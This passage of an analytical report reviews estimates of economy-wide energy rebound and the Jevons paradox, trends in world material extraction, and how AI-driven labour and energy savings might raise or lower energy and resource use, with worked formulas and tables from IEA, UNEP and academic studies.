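Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2022), in *Do energy efficiency improvements reduce energy use?*, applied a similar method to monthly data from 2008 to 2019 for France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. They summarised 41 to 56 additional economic series for each country in two composite variables and added those to the equations, to account for other economic changes that might explain the movements in energy use. The estimated rebound after two years ranged from 78 to 101%,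 and every country's margin of error included 100%. Leaving out the composite variables made little difference to the estimates.

The method's weak point is that it attributes unexplained drops in energy use to efficiency, when a mild winter also causes them. Seasonal adjustment removes the normal difference between January and July, but not the effect of an unusually warm January. When the weather returns to normal, so does energy use, and in these equations that recovery is indistinguishable from a 100% rebound. Berner and colleagues add series on matters such as employment, prices and trade, but these would not obviously correct for the problem. If temporary disturbances make up a large part of the supposed efficiency gains, the estimates are too high.

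The estimate can also be too low if part of the rebound happens at once. When a carmaker introduces a more efficient engine in a heavier car, for example, monthly figures show only the net saving. Bruns and colleagues give an example in which a quarter of the expected saving is lost immediately. A true rebound of 50% would then be estimated at 33%. The error shrinks as the true rebound approaches 100% and reverses above 100%, so a true rebound of 125% would be estimated at 133%.

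The method also misses efficiency gains that come with labour savings. Such gains would probably appear in the equations as a shock to GDP, since the technology also raises output. Many uses of AI would fall into this group. For example, software that schedules a factory better can save both staff time and electricity. The 78 to 101% range therefore applies to technologies that save little besides energy.

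A third estimate near 100% comes from Sebastian Rausch and Hagen Schwerin, who fitted a general equilibrium model to American data for 1960 to 2011 and found a rebound of 102%. In their model, firms choose a machine's efficiency when they buy it and cannot change it later. They buy more efficient machines when machines become cheaper or energy becomes more expensive. Cheaper machines always increase total energy use in the model, whatever its parameter values. Backfire from cheaper machines is therefore an assumption of the model, and the data determine only the extent to which rising energy prices offset it.

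Stern, a co-author of both time-series studies, calls Rausch and Schwerin's calibration probably the most credible to date, but accepts that it is easy to question whether their work or the American time-series study isolated an efficiency gain. In his survey, he finds that most model-based estimates fall between 50 and 100% and concludes that economists still have no definitive answer.

### The case for smaller estimates

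Gillingham and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2013 that economy-wide rebound is at most 60%, a limit they took from Barker and co-authors, and that talk of backfire is a distraction. In their later review, they accepted that lower energy prices could cause noticeable rebound, but expected little from growth because producers and consumers cannot easily replace other goods and inputs with energy. The disagreement is again about elasticities of substitution.

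Respending may even save energy. Karen Turner points out that a dollar's worth of fuel takes more energy to supply than a dollar's worth of most other things, so energy use can fall further when people move their spending from fuel to restaurants. Energy companies also use a lot of energy, so when customers need less petrol, refineries burn less fuel. Studies that count only the petrol leave out this saving.

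Rebound also depends on what causes the efficiency gain. Don Fullerton and Chi Ta modelled a standard that forces consumers to buy efficient but expensive products. With plausible parameters, the rebound was negative because people had less money to spend on everything else, much as Besen and Johnson had argued against Khazzoom. This result gives little reason to expect a small rebound from AI, since firms mostly adopt AI to cut costs. Fullerton and Ta also found that a standard already in force can increase rebound. If the law already requires a certain level of efficiency, a cheaper way of reaching it saves no additional energy but leaves consumers with more money to spend.

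Steven Nadel, director of the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, objected in the trade publication Utility Dive that the studies behind the 50% figure mostly assume rational consumers and perfect markets. He described the measured effects as real "but generally modest". His criticism applies to the general equilibrium models but not to the time-series estimates, which are even higher. Direct rebound is easier to measure than the economy-wide effect, so well-measured effects will tend to look modest.

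### Do energy forecasts already include rebound?

Brockway and colleagues argue that widely used energy scenarios leave out much of the rebound and may therefore underestimate future demand. Energy use per unit of world GDP has fallen by about 1.2% a year since 1971. In the scenarios they examined, it falls by about 2.5% a year between 2020 and 2030, a rate the world reached in only 4 of the 47 years to 2018. If it kept falling at 1.2% a year, energy use after ten years would be about 14% higher than in those scenarios for the same GDP.

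The International Energy Agency, which publishes some of the best-known energy scenarios, told Utility Dive that rebound effects "are an essential part of our analysis". It said that real-world data often show substantially less rebound than macroeconomic models do, and that some rebound is welcome, such as when families in poor countries can afford better lighting. The agency said its statement was not a direct response to the review.

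Both sides can be right, because "rebound" covers several mechanisms. According to Brockway and colleagues, the agency's model includes the direct effect for some services and the effect of lower energy prices. But the model leaves out respending and treats GDP as a fixed assumption, so an efficiency gain cannot make the economy grow. In its 2012 outlook, the agency assumed a total rebound of 10%, which would be low even for direct rebound alone. Later editions do not mention the figure.

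The climate models behind many of the scenarios used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, have a different limitation. Some take economic growth as given. Others calculate growth, but modellers first choose a path for energy use per unit of GDP and then adjust the efficiency assumptions until the model reproduces it. A model adjusted this way cannot show how much energy an efficiency gain would save, because the modellers set its energy use per unit of GDP in advance.

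The scenarios may still account for some rebound, because a forecast that extends the historical trend in energy use per unit of GDP already reflects how people responded to past efficiency gains. The risk comes from assuming that energy use per unit of GDP will fall faster than this trend. Brockway and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency gains driven by energy taxes or costly standards may also cause less rebound than the costless gains considered in most studies. Still, earlier work by Stern gives their concern some support, finding that the agency's recent forecasts had overestimated how fast energy use per unit of GDP would fall.

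### A working range

For technologies that save both energy and money, 50 to 100% is a reasonable range for the economy-wide rebound over several years. The lower half of that range has somewhat better support. General equilibrium models cluster around 60%, while the estimates near 100% depend either on an uncertain interpretation of unexplained changes in energy use or on a model in which cheaper machines always raise energy use. Figures below 50% are plausible where producers can't easily substitute energy for labour and capital.

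Even when rebound is 100%, an efficiency gain leaves people with more heating, transport and goods than before. Backfire (rebound above 100%) is possible, particularly when the gain occurs in the energy sector or in industries whose sales respond strongly to price. However, the evidence does not show that backfire is normal.

The range applies only to the energy that a technology saves. It does not include any extra energy use that follows when AI replaces labour, as in the house-building example.

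## What happened to total extraction as efficiency rose

The world extracts more than three times as much material as it did in 1970, although it uses about a third less for each dollar of output. Past efficiency gains were therefore too small to offset growth. It is harder to tell whether the gains caused some of that growth, because population and incomes rose over the same decades.

### The world's material accounts

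The United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* estimates that the weight of everything people mine, quarry, pump, harvest or feed to grazing animals rose from 30.9 billion tonnes in 1970 to 95.1 billion in 2020. Its modelled figure for 2024 is 106.6 billion tonnes.

| Material | 1970 (billion tonnes) | 2020 (billion tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomass (crops, timber, grazed plants, fish) | 12.6 | 24.8 | 2.0 times |
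| Fossil fuels | 6.1 | 15.4 | 2.5 times |
| Metal ores | 2.7 | 9.6 | 3.6 times |
| Non-metallic minerals (mostly sand, gravel and clay) | 9.6 | 45.3 | 4.7 times |
| Total | 30.9 | 95.1 | 3.1 times |

Non-metallic minerals, which go mainly into construction, account for more than half of the increase. Fuels and metal ores made up only about a quarter of total extraction in 2020, so the total is a poor guide to drilling and metal mining. Ore tonnage can also grow faster than metal production. Companies tend to use the easiest deposits first, and the European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups, points out in *Decoupling Debunked* that the remaining ones take more energy and resources to extract.

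More recent figures are higher. UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives world material consumption as 92.1 billion tonnes in 2015 and 115.1 billion in 2022. Global material consumption equals global extraction because one country's imports are another's exports. That is a 25% increase in seven years, while the growth rates in UNEP's 2024 report imply only about 11% for the same period. Revisions this large make it hard to tell whether growth has recently sped up or slowed, but they do not affect the long upward trend.

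UNEP expects extraction in 2060 to be 60% above its 2020 level if policies do not change. Ecologic Institute (2025) puts this at 160 billion tonnes a year. Reaching that level from 115 billion tonnes in 2022 would take growth of less than 0.9% a year, a marked slowdown from the average of 2.3% since 1970. In UNEP's most ambitious policy scenario, material use grows by about 30% less than it otherwise would.

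### The Generalized Jevons Paradox

*The Generalized Jevons Paradox and the Future of Energy*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Oman, Espagne and Fressoz (2026), argues that efficiency and total resource use have risen together in the world economy as a whole. It measures efficiency as world GDP per unit of resource used or greenhouse gas emitted, and compares this with total use or emissions each year.

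A straight line relating efficiency to greenhouse gas emissions between 1900 and 2023 accounts for 88% of the variation in emissions (R² = 0.88). Each extra dollar of output per kilogram of emissions went with 16.9 billion more tonnes of emissions a year. Over roughly the last half-century, the R² is 0.84 for water and 0.87 for the nitrogen farmers use. Total energy use also rose almost in step with electricity's share of it (0.97), although electrification is not the same as efficiency.

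The paper's other main argument is that new energy sources have added to old ones instead of replacing them. Coal overtook wood as a share of British energy, but miners needed timber to hold up tunnel roofs. In the early twentieth century, British mines used 3 to 4.5 million cubic metres of pit props a year, while the whole country had burned at most about 3.6 million cubic metres of firewood a year in the mid-eighteenth century. Oil also depends on coal, which steelmakers burn to make the metal for wells, tankers and cars. In the 1930s it took about 7 tonnes of coal to build a car, roughly the weight of the oil the car would burn in its lifetime. More recently, renewables have gained share while the world's fossil fuel use has kept rising.

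Oman and colleagues count only three materials whose world consumption has fallen, which are sheep wool, asbestos and mercury. None is a good example of efficiency reducing use. Synthetic fibres took much of wool's market, and governments restricted asbestos and mercury because they are poisonous.

The history of pit props is weaker evidence against the idea of an energy transition than it first appears. Coal gave Britain far more heat than the same volume of wood could have, so the country needed much less wood for each unit of energy. A new fuel can replace an old one in most of its uses while consumption of both rises, if the economy grows fast enough. Judging whether solar panels have displaced coal requires knowing how much coal the world would have burned without them, which total consumption doesn't show.

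Oman and colleagues present the pattern as a reason for caution about forecasts in which cleaner technology reduces fossil fuel use. They do not call it an economic "law", and they note that the population and economic growth of the twentieth century may not happen again.

Their paper also includes a counterexample. Coal was expensive during the First World War, and American firms went to great lengths to save it. Between 1915 and 1930, power stations cut their carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour by four fifths, railways cut emissions per tonne-kilometre of freight by 30%, and blast furnaces cut emissions per tonne of steel by 22%. American coal consumption fell after the war. Some customers probably switched to oil and gas, but efficiency clearly did not cause backfire in this case.

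### Studies of single commodities

World totals can hide exceptions, so some researchers have looked at one activity at a time. Dahmus (2014), in *Can Efficiency Improvements Reduce Resource Consumption?*, tested whether efficiency had improved faster than output had grown in ten activities, including pig iron and aluminium production, nitrogen fertiliser, coal-fired electricity, air travel and household refrigeration. If aluminium output grows by 5% a year, for example, smelters must cut energy use per tonne by nearly 5% a year just to keep their total energy use constant.

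Over the long run, efficiency did not grow faster than output in any of the ten activities. Over shorter periods it sometimes did, which Dahmus attributed to efficiency standards, price pressure and industry upheaval. Standards and high energy prices save energy without making the service much cheaper, so they cause little rebound.

Christopher Magee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Tessaleno Devezas of the University of Beira Interior in Portugal looked for the Jevons paradox in a larger set of 57 materials and technologies, including ammonia, polyester, crude oil and transistors. MIT's *Technological progress alone won't stem resource use* describes their simple model, which they built from the rate of technical improvement, population and income growth, and the elasticity of demand.

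As with energy, if designers cut the material in each product by g% a year, total use changes by about (e − 1)g% a year, where e is the elasticity, plus growth from population and income. If that growth is 3% a year and e is 0.5, designers would have to save about 6% a year to keep material use level.

Magee and Devezas found no fall in total material use in any of the 57 cases. They later identified six materials whose use had declined. Most were toxic substances, such as asbestos and thallium, that governments had restricted, and another was wool. (Thallium is missing from the IMF paper's list of exceptions, so that list is probably incomplete.)

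Efficiency gains rarely outpaced growth in these results, but this doesn't show how large the rebound was, because rising incomes can increase resource use even when rebound is small.

Counting materials separately can also make resource use look better or worse than it is. Wool use declined partly because people bought polyester instead, which is made from oil. The world consumes more silicon than ever because engineers have found so many uses for transistors, but the Breakthrough Institute's *How Much Does Material Consumption Matter for the Environment?* raises the possibility that some of it replaces more harmful activities. For example, a video call that replaces a flight adds a little to silicon use but saves much more fuel.

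In *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox*, Fix (2024) is less hopeful about such replacement. Fix accepts that an efficient car or computer may well reduce its owner's energy use, but argues that the same doesn't hold for society as a whole. Oman and colleagues cite Fix's evidence on computing, where manufacturers used almost all of the efficiency gains to put chips into more devices rather than to save energy or materials.

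### Why correlation does not show that efficiency caused the growth

Efficiency in the IMF paper is GDP divided by resource use, which makes a strong correlation between efficiency and resource use hard to avoid. Suppose GDP grows by 3% a year for fifty years and resource use by 2%, and that population and incomes account for all the growth in resource use. Efficiency then rises by about 1% a year, and the R² between efficiency and resource use is above 0.99, even though efficiency did nothing to increase use.

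Any two quantities that climb steadily will correlate. Oman and colleagues repeated their regressions with methods that are less sensitive to unusual years, but this does not address that problem. They argue that spurious correlation is not a concern because they do not study movements around the trend. This defence is reasonable if the regressions only describe the past, but it does not support a causal claim.

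Nitrogen use and material extraction both grew faster when efficiency was falling than when it was improving, which fits the Jevons paradox poorly. Farmers' nitrogen use grew fivefold between 1960 and 1984, while nitrogen efficiency fell. Over the next decade, as efficiency began to improve, nitrogen use grew by only 11%. UNEP's figures show that extraction of all materials grew by 3.5% a year between 2000 and 2012, during a long decline in GDP per tonne, and by about 1% a year from 2012 to 2020, after GDP per tonne had started to improve. Some of this is arithmetic, because a surge in resource use lowers GDP per tonne. But the main cause of the surge in extraction was construction in middle-income countries, especially in Asia, rather than better technology.

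Total extraction equals population times GDP per person times extraction per dollar of GDP, which lets us separate the contribution of each factor. The following breakdown uses UNEP's figures, in 2014 dollars.

| | 1970 | 2024 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 3.7 billion | 8.1 billion | 2.19 |
| GDP per person | $4,882 | $11,591 | 2.37 |
| Extraction per dollar | 1.71 kg | 1.14 kg | 0.66 |
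| Total extraction | 30.9 billion tonnes | 106.6 billion tonnes | 3.45 |

If extraction per dollar had stayed at its 1970 level while population and incomes grew as they did, the world would have extracted about 161 billion tonnes in 2024. Efficiency appears to have saved 54 billion tonnes. Brookes would object that incomes would have grown less without the efficiency gains. We can't rule that out from the table, but we can use it to calculate how much growth the gains would have to explain.

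GDP grew 5.2-fold over the period, or 3.1% a year. Efficiency raised total extraction only if, without the efficiency gains, the world would have extracted less than the 106.6 billion tonnes it did. At the 1970 rate of extraction per dollar, GDP would then have grown less than 3.45-fold, or 2.3% a year. Backfire therefore requires the fall in extraction per dollar to have caused at least a quarter of the annual GDP growth rate since 1970.

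Extraction per dollar of output fell by about 0.8% a year, so resource savings would have had to add about 0.8 percentage points to annual growth to cause backfire, a net rise in extraction. That seems too much for resource savings alone. In standard growth theory, if raw materials make up a tenth of costs, using 1% less of them per unit of output raises output by about 0.1%, so the savings added less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. Many of the technologies that saved materials also saved labour, and their total effect on growth was much larger, but in that case most of the extra extraction came from the labour savings.

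The calculation is rough because extraction per dollar also falls when people spend more of their income on haircuts or software, even if no factory becomes more efficient. The measure already includes any rebound, so the engineering savings were probably larger than the table suggests. Still, the result is consistent with the causal estimates for energy, most of which find that rebound offsets only part of the savings.

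### Rich countries and the materials in their imports

Several countries have cut emissions while their economies grew, which economists call absolute decoupling. Britain now emits about half as much greenhouse gas as it did in 1990, although its economy is much larger. Iddo Wernick of Rockefeller University traced US demand for 100 commodities since 1900. According to a summary by Human Progress, a website that documents improvements in living standards, the US economy began to grow faster than its material use around 1970, and demand for many of the commodities fell outright.

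One concern is that rich countries have moved their mines and factories abroad. Britain, France and Norway all have low-carbon electricity, but Oman and colleagues found that a large part of the emissions from what their residents buy occurs in other countries. Wernick reports that decoupling appears in the national accounts of the European Union and Japan, but that much of the environmental damage from their consumption occurs in the distant countries that supply the resources.

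Statisticians measure a country's material use in two ways. Domestic material consumption is the weight of what the country extracts and imports, minus what it exports. An imported car adds only its own weight, although making it took far more ore and coal. The material footprint includes that ore and coal and assigns them to the country where the final buyer lives.

High-income countries' domestic material consumption was 24.1 billion tonnes in 2022, according to the UN Statistics Division. Their material footprint, which includes the materials used to produce their imports, was 24% higher, at 29.8 billion tonnes. But UNEP finds that this footprint has stayed roughly level since the 2008–2009 financial crisis, while their economies have grown. North America's footprint per person fell by 17% between 2000 and 2020. Moving factories abroad cannot explain either result, because the footprint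 would still count the materials behind the imported goods.

The footprint levelled off rather than falling, and the domestic consumption of high-income countries rose by 3.4% between 2015 and 2022. Oman and colleagues cite research that found relative but not absolute decoupling between GDP and the material footprint. The European Environmental Bureau considers it highly doubtful that decoupling could be large enough for economies to keep growing without adding to environmental pressures.

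Saturation may explain the plateau better than efficiency does. Rich countries built most of their roads, sewers and housing decades ago and now mainly repair them. Upper-middle-income countries, including China, are still building. By 2022 their footprint had reached 23.8 tonnes per person, slightly above the 23.3 tonnes in high-income countries. Lower-middle-income countries were at 5.3 tonnes and low-income countries at 3.1.

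Future extraction therefore depends heavily on how many poorer countries go through the same construction boom. India extracted about 5 tonnes per person in 2020 and China about 22. If India reached China's level with no population growth, it would extract over 20 billion tonnes more each year, more than a fifth of the world total for 2020. Much of that would be sand and stone, and the timing would depend more on how fast Indian incomes rise than on how sparingly builders use concrete.

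## How AI's labour and energy savings change resource use

AI usually lowers energy use when it saves energy directly, but usually raises it when it saves labour, because goods become cheaper and people buy more of them. Estimates of the overall effect differ widely. For the United States, one study estimates an extra 0.03% of national energy use each year. Another estimates an increase of about 6% of the energy used by commercial buildings, factories and commercial transport, if firms adopted AI for every suitable task. Much of the disagreement is about how many more goods and services people would buy.

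### How cheaper labour changes energy use

As in the earlier house-building example, a firm that uses AI to cut its labour costs can sell more, even if AI saves it no energy directly. Suppose the firm uses only labour and energy, and AI lowers the cost of a given amount of work by a%. Let s be labour's share of the firm's costs, e the price elasticity of demand for its product, and σ the elasticity of substitution between labour and energy. The product becomes about s × a% cheaper, so customers buy about e × s × a% more of it. If the firm still used the same amount of energy per unit, its energy use would grow by the same percentage.

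However, labour is now cheap relative to energy, which gives the firm a reason to use more labour and less energy. A haulier might have software replan every route each hour, which takes more planning but less diesel. The ratio of labour to energy rises by σ × a%. For output to stay the same, the changes in labour and energy, each weighted by its cost share, must add up to zero. Energy use per unit of output therefore falls by s × σ × a%. Combining this with the higher sales gives

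change in energy use ≈ a × s × (e − σ)

If labour costs fall by 10% and labour makes up 30% of total costs, the price falls by 3%. With a demand elasticity of 0.8, sales then rise by 2.4%. Labour also replaces some energy, and with an elasticity of substitution of 0.4, energy use per unit of output falls by 1.2%. Total energy use therefore rises by about 1.2%. If the two elasticities were swapped, it would fall by about 1.2%.

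The rule is accurate only for small changes. In the house-building example, it gives a 10% rise in steel use instead of the exact 12%. It also assumes that the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, that doubling all inputs doubles output, and that wages and energy prices don't change. Real firms also buy machines and materials, but the rule still works for them if σ measures how readily they replace energy with labour in particular. The rule also leaves out the energy that the AI itself uses, so if a firm replaces warehouse workers with robots, the robots' electricity has to be added to the result.

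AI often saves energy as well as labour. By similar reasoning, the rebound from an energy-efficiency gain is energy's cost share times e, plus the cost share of everything else times σ. When e is 1, this is the formula Böhringer and Rivers used. If energy makes up 5% of costs and the elasticities are the same as before, the rebound is 42%. In such an industry, an efficiency gain of about 2% would cancel the extra energy use from 10% cheaper labour.

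Across the economy, AI would probably change wages. If AI makes workers more productive and their pay rises to match, labour is no cheaper relative to energy than before, and firms have no reason to substitute one for the other. Energy use would then grow about as fast as output, unless energy became more expensive or people spent their extra income on things that take little energy to produce. The effect on energy use therefore depends largely on how much AI adds to economic growth.

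### How much energy AI-driven growth would use

Harding and Moreno-Cruz (2024) estimated this growth effect for the United States in *Watts and Bots*. They started with scores for how far AI could help with each of 19,265 work tasks, and averaged them by occupation and then by industry. Following the economist Daron Acemoglu, they assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of the suitable tasks and would save 27% of the labour cost on each. Under these assumptions, AI raises output by up to 0.23%, depending on the industry. They also assumed that each industry's energy use grows in proportion to its output.

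The result is an extra 28 petajoules a year, or 0.03% of American energy use. Even if energy use rose by the same amount every year for a decade, the total increase would be only about 0.3%.

Nearly half of the 28 petajoules comes from education, and that part is hard to believe. In the underlying data, education uses 16 petajoules per billion dollars of output, about 30 times as much as selling and repairing cars. At that rate, American education would use about 5,400 petajoules a year, three quarters of the energy a government survey found for all commercial buildings. The two sources may count energy differently, but the education figure still looks far too high, and correcting it would probably make the estimate even smaller.

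Harding and Moreno-Cruz say their estimate could also be too high because it ignores any energy that AI saves, or too low because it ignores new kinds of work and any improvement AI makes to machines. Georgia Tech's *AI Increases Productivity, And That Comes With Energy Costs* (2025) adds that they assumed each sector would stay about the same size. The assumption that firms use AI for only 23% of suitable tasks may already be out of date, since in three years AI agents have gone from doing tasks that take a person minutes to doing tasks that take hours.

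The International Energy Agency (IEA) made a similar calculation for the whole world in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), using growth estimates from the OECD. The OECD's economists used experiments on how much faster people work with AI to estimate productivity gains for each sector, then traced the effects through trade. They estimate that AI could make world GDP 1.3 to 3.8% higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be. Using its energy models, the IEA estimates that this extra growth would raise energy demand by 0.9 to 2.6%, or 6 to 19 exajoules. The higher figure is about as much energy as Japan uses in a year. The IEA's summary gives the increase as 1 to 4%, but 19 exajoules fits the 0.9 to 2.6% range better.

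Energy demand thus rises by about 0.7% for each extra 1% of GDP. It rises more slowly than GDP mainly because most of the growth occurs in rich countries and in services such as finance and software, which need little energy for each dollar of output. Since the mid-2000s, energy use per person in advanced economies has fallen by 15% while GDP per person has grown by a quarter. The IEA expects these economies' total energy use to keep falling, and even in its highest AI case, their use would only stay at today's level. In that case, energy use in emerging and developing economies would grow by 16% by 2035, compared with 13% on current trends.

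This reasoning fits AI that helps people in offices, but it fits less well if AI also runs factories and drives lorries, because growth in those industries takes much more energy. The growth estimates are also uncertain. The IEA cites forecasts of GDP gains over the next ten years that range from Acemoglu's 0.92 to 1.6% to Goldman Sachs's 7%. At the same ratio of 0.7, a 7% gain in GDP would raise energy demand by about 5%. The effect could be much larger if AI took over most work.

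### How much energy AI could save

AI also saves energy directly. Steelmakers in Brazil use software that forecasts conditions inside a blast furnace so operators can run the furnace with less fuel. Other systems adjust heating and ventilation in large buildings. The delivery company UPS measured fuel savings of 8 to 10% from its route-planning software, according to He and colleagues. Many of these systems are small models that need far less computing than a chatbot, so the energy they use offsets little of the energy they save.

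The IEA estimates that known applications like these could save 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. It calls this a potential rather than a forecast, because the estimate assumes that results from individual projects hold across whole sectors and that firms adopt the technology widely within ten years. Energy companies told the agency their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Old equipment is another, since only about 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart meters. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out applications not yet invented.

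The estimated saving of 13.5 exajoules excludes rebound. The IEA notes as a further uncertainty that cheaper energy services could raise demand. If economy-wide rebound is 50 to 100%, the range most models support, the lasting saving would be between zero and about 7 exajoules.

The growth effect of 6 to 19 exajoules would then be at least as large as the saving in nearly all combinations. The IEA warns against adding its figures together, because some are much less certain than others. The saving and the growth effect also both depend on how quickly firms adopt AI, so slow adoption would reduce both. Still, the comparison gives little reason to expect that known uses of AI will reduce world energy demand much by 2035.

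Projections to the end of the century are less favourable. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a standard model of the world economy and the climate. They report carbon emissions, which roughly track fossil fuel use under the weak climate policy in their main scenario. In their more cautious case, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did. Income per person then grows by 2.1% a year in 2100, compared with 1.8% without AI, and annual emissions that year are 76 billion tonnes instead of 62 billion. Faster growth adds about 13 billion tonnes and computing about 10 billion, while AI's savings remove roughly 8 billion.

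To cancel the increase, AI would have to cut the emissions from each dollar of world output by about 28%. However, the model has no separate energy sector. It calculates emissions from the amount of capital, such as buildings and machines, so any growth that adds capital also adds emissions unless policy or better technology reduces them. The result might be quite different if people spent most of their extra income on software and medical care.

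### An estimate for each sector of the US economy

He and colleagues tried to combine AI's energy savings with the extra demand it causes, sector by sector. They had existing measures of each occupation's exposure to AI and government data on energy use by sector, so they assigned each occupation to the sector where most of its work happens. Office workers went to commercial buildings, machine operators to industry, and lorry drivers to commercial transport. They then used the average exposure of a sector's workers as the share of the sector's energy that AI might affect.

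For industry, this average is 24%. Industry uses 18.9 quadrillion British thermal units (quads) of energy, so 4.5 quads are exposed. One quad is 293 terawatt-hours, or slightly more than an exajoule. The method assumes only that AI changes operations roughly in proportion to how much of the work it can do, not that a machine operator personally uses a furnace's fuel.

He and colleagues calculate the change in a sector's energy use as

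ΔE = αE[(1 − η)(1 + ε) − 1] + E_new

where E is the exposed energy and α is the share of possible adoption that has happened. The energy saving per unit of activity is η, the extra activity that follows is ε, and E_new is energy for services that did not exist before AI. The saving and the extra activity cancel out when ε = η ÷ (1 − η).

For tasks that AI takes over completely, the paper assumes energy savings of 10 to 55% and a 30 to 100% increase in activity. For tasks where AI only assists a worker, it assumes savings of 3 to 15% and an increase of 2 to 20%. It then multiplies the extra activity by a factor for each sector. The factor is 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings, since people want only so much heating and office space, and 1.5 to 2.5 for industry and transport, where customers are expected to respond more strongly to lower prices.

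They drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges, assuming full adoption and no new services. The table shows the results in quads. Its figures for savings and extra activity are averages calculated from the assumed ranges.

| | Commercial buildings | Industry | Commercial transport | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | 6.8 | 18.9 | 10.2 | 35.9 |
| Exposed energy | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 12.1 |
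| Energy saving per unit of activity | 15% | 17% | 21% | |
| Extra activity | 12% | 55% | 69% | |
| Net change in energy use (median) | −0.22 | +1.25 | +1.12 | +2.16 |
| 90% range | −0.50 to +0.08 | +0.49 to +2.19 | +0.40 to +2.02 | +0.52 to +4.12 |

The total increase of 2.16 quads is more than three times what American data centres used in 2023. Most of it would occur in states with a lot of heavy industry. Texas would account for about 0.43 quads and New York for 0.04.

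Almost none of this has happened yet. He and colleagues also measured exposure by how much people already use Anthropic's Claude models for work. On that measure, exposed energy falls from 12.1 quads to about 1.4, most of it in commercial buildings, where they expect savings. Their results, applied to present use, imply a saving of about 0.06 quads in commercial buildings and an increase of about 0.07 quads in industry and transport, so the net effect would be close to zero.

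### How far the result depends on assumed demand

He and colleagues report that industry and transport use more energy in over 99% of the random draws, and that commercial buildings save energy in 88%. These percentages show only how much of the assumed range lies on each side of the breakeven point. He and colleagues acknowledge that they are not probabilities of what will happen.

In all three sectors, energy use rises once the demand multiplier exceeds about 0.8, whatever the mix of tasks. The range for commercial buildings ends at 0.7, while the ranges for industry and transport begin at 1.5, so whether a sector saves energy depends largely on the choice of multiplier. With average values for everything else, a multiplier of 1 in all three sectors raises total energy use by about 0.7 quads, including an increase in commercial buildings. A multiplier of 0.5 lowers the total by about the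 same amount.

He and colleagues had no AI-specific rebound estimates, so they relied on studies of other technologies. Those studies usually report rebound as a share of the expected saving, whereas ε is the percentage increase in activity. If AI saves 40% of the energy in a task, a 55% rebound corresponds to only about 37% more activity. When He and colleagues made this conversion, the total halved to 1.08 quads. No sector's result changed sign, because the multipliers of around 2 still raised the response in industry and transport above the breakeven point.

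The size of the implied rebound is another reason for doubt. In industry, an expected 17% saving becomes a 29% increase in exposed energy use, a rebound of about 270%, whereas Bentzen's estimate for American manufacturing was 24%. The implied rebound in transport is also above 250%, compared with a long-run average of 32% in studies of driving.

AI could cause a much larger response than a better engine does because it also cuts labour costs. The labour rule gives a rough estimate. If labour makes up 30% of industry's costs and AI does all of the exposed 24% of the work for free, costs would fall by about 7%. With a demand elasticity of 0.8, industrial output would then rise by about 6%. He and colleagues' assumptions imply a rise of roughly 13% for the whole sector, which would require an elasticity of about 1.7.

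With 6% more output and the same energy savings, industry would use about 0.3 quads more energy than now. If firms can also substitute cheap labour for energy, with an elasticity of 0.4, industry would use about 0.2 quads less than now. This rough check suggests that the direction of the change in industry's energy use is less certain than the 99% figure implies.

He and colleagues argue more convincingly that governments should collect better data on how customers respond when AI lowers prices. Their estimate may also be too low in some respects, because it leaves out new services and applies the extra activity only to the exposed part of each sector. A factory that sells more goods uses more energy in all of its operations. The scores for what AI can do also come from work with language models, and robots that could do physical jobs would expose far more of industry's energy use.

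### Saved time and self-driving vehicles

Saving a worker's time usually saves proportionally much less energy. In one experiment that the IEA cites, people finished professional writing tasks 40% faster with AI, but an office needs about as much heating and light whether its staff write one report or two. The firm saves that energy only if it rents less space or closes earlier. This is why He and colleagues assume energy savings of only 3 to 15% where AI assists workers. If people get the time off instead, the effect depends on what they do with it. For example, driving for an afternoon can easily use more energy than working at a desk.

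The time that self-driving cars free up could matter more, because time is a large part of what people give up to make a trip. Studies of fuel prices can't show how much further people would travel if they could work or sleep on the way. Zia Wadud and co-authors, cited by He and colleagues, project up to 60% more vehicle travel. With 60% more travel, cars would have to use 37.5% less energy per mile to keep total energy use constant. Bruce Schaller, also cited by He and colleagues, measured a 50 to 150% increase in vehicle travel from ride-hailing. Driverless taxis could have a similar effect, since they too would travel empty between passengers.

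The 2.16 quads exclude private cars, which use about 14.6 quads a year in the United States, more than all commercial transport. If people drove 60% more with no change in efficiency, cars would use almost 9 more quads a year. That is an extreme case, because smoother driving and electric motors would offset some or all of the increase.

In freight, the main saving is the driver's pay. Suppose a driver accounts for 40% of the cost of a lorry journey and the demand elasticity is 0.5. Removing the driver would make freight up to 40% cheaper, and the full 40% cut would increase the distance lorries travel by about 29%. Lorries would then have to use 23% less fuel per mile to keep total fuel use from rising, more than twice what UPS saved with better routes.

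## Cheaper extraction of oil, gas and metals

When extraction gets cheaper, output rises by much less than costs fall, because people do not buy much more petrol or copper at a lower price. If AI cut extraction costs by a tenth of a commodity's price, long-run output would probably rise by only 1 to 4%. Most of the savings oil companies have reported so far are well below a tenth.

### How much output rises when costs fall

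Suppose AI lowers the cost of extracting a commodity by a fraction k of its price. If the price stayed the same, producers would earn as much extra on each unit as they would from a price rise of k, so they expand. Their extra output pushes the price down, and buyers take more. Let es be the elasticity of supply and ed the elasticity of demand. If the price changes by p, supply changes by es × (k + p) and demand by −ed × p. The two must be equal, which gives

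change in price = −k × es ÷ (es + ed)

change in output = k × es × ed ÷ (es + ed)

If k is 10%, es is 1 and ed is 0.4, the price falls by 7.1% and output rises by 2.9%.

Output can rise by at most ed × k, here 4%, because the price can fall by no more than the full cost saving, and buyers who pay 10% less take only 4% more. Even if producers responded three times as strongly (es = 3), output would rise by just 3.5%. The 4% limit assumes that the amount people want at each price stays the same, so it would not apply if AI also made the economy grow faster.

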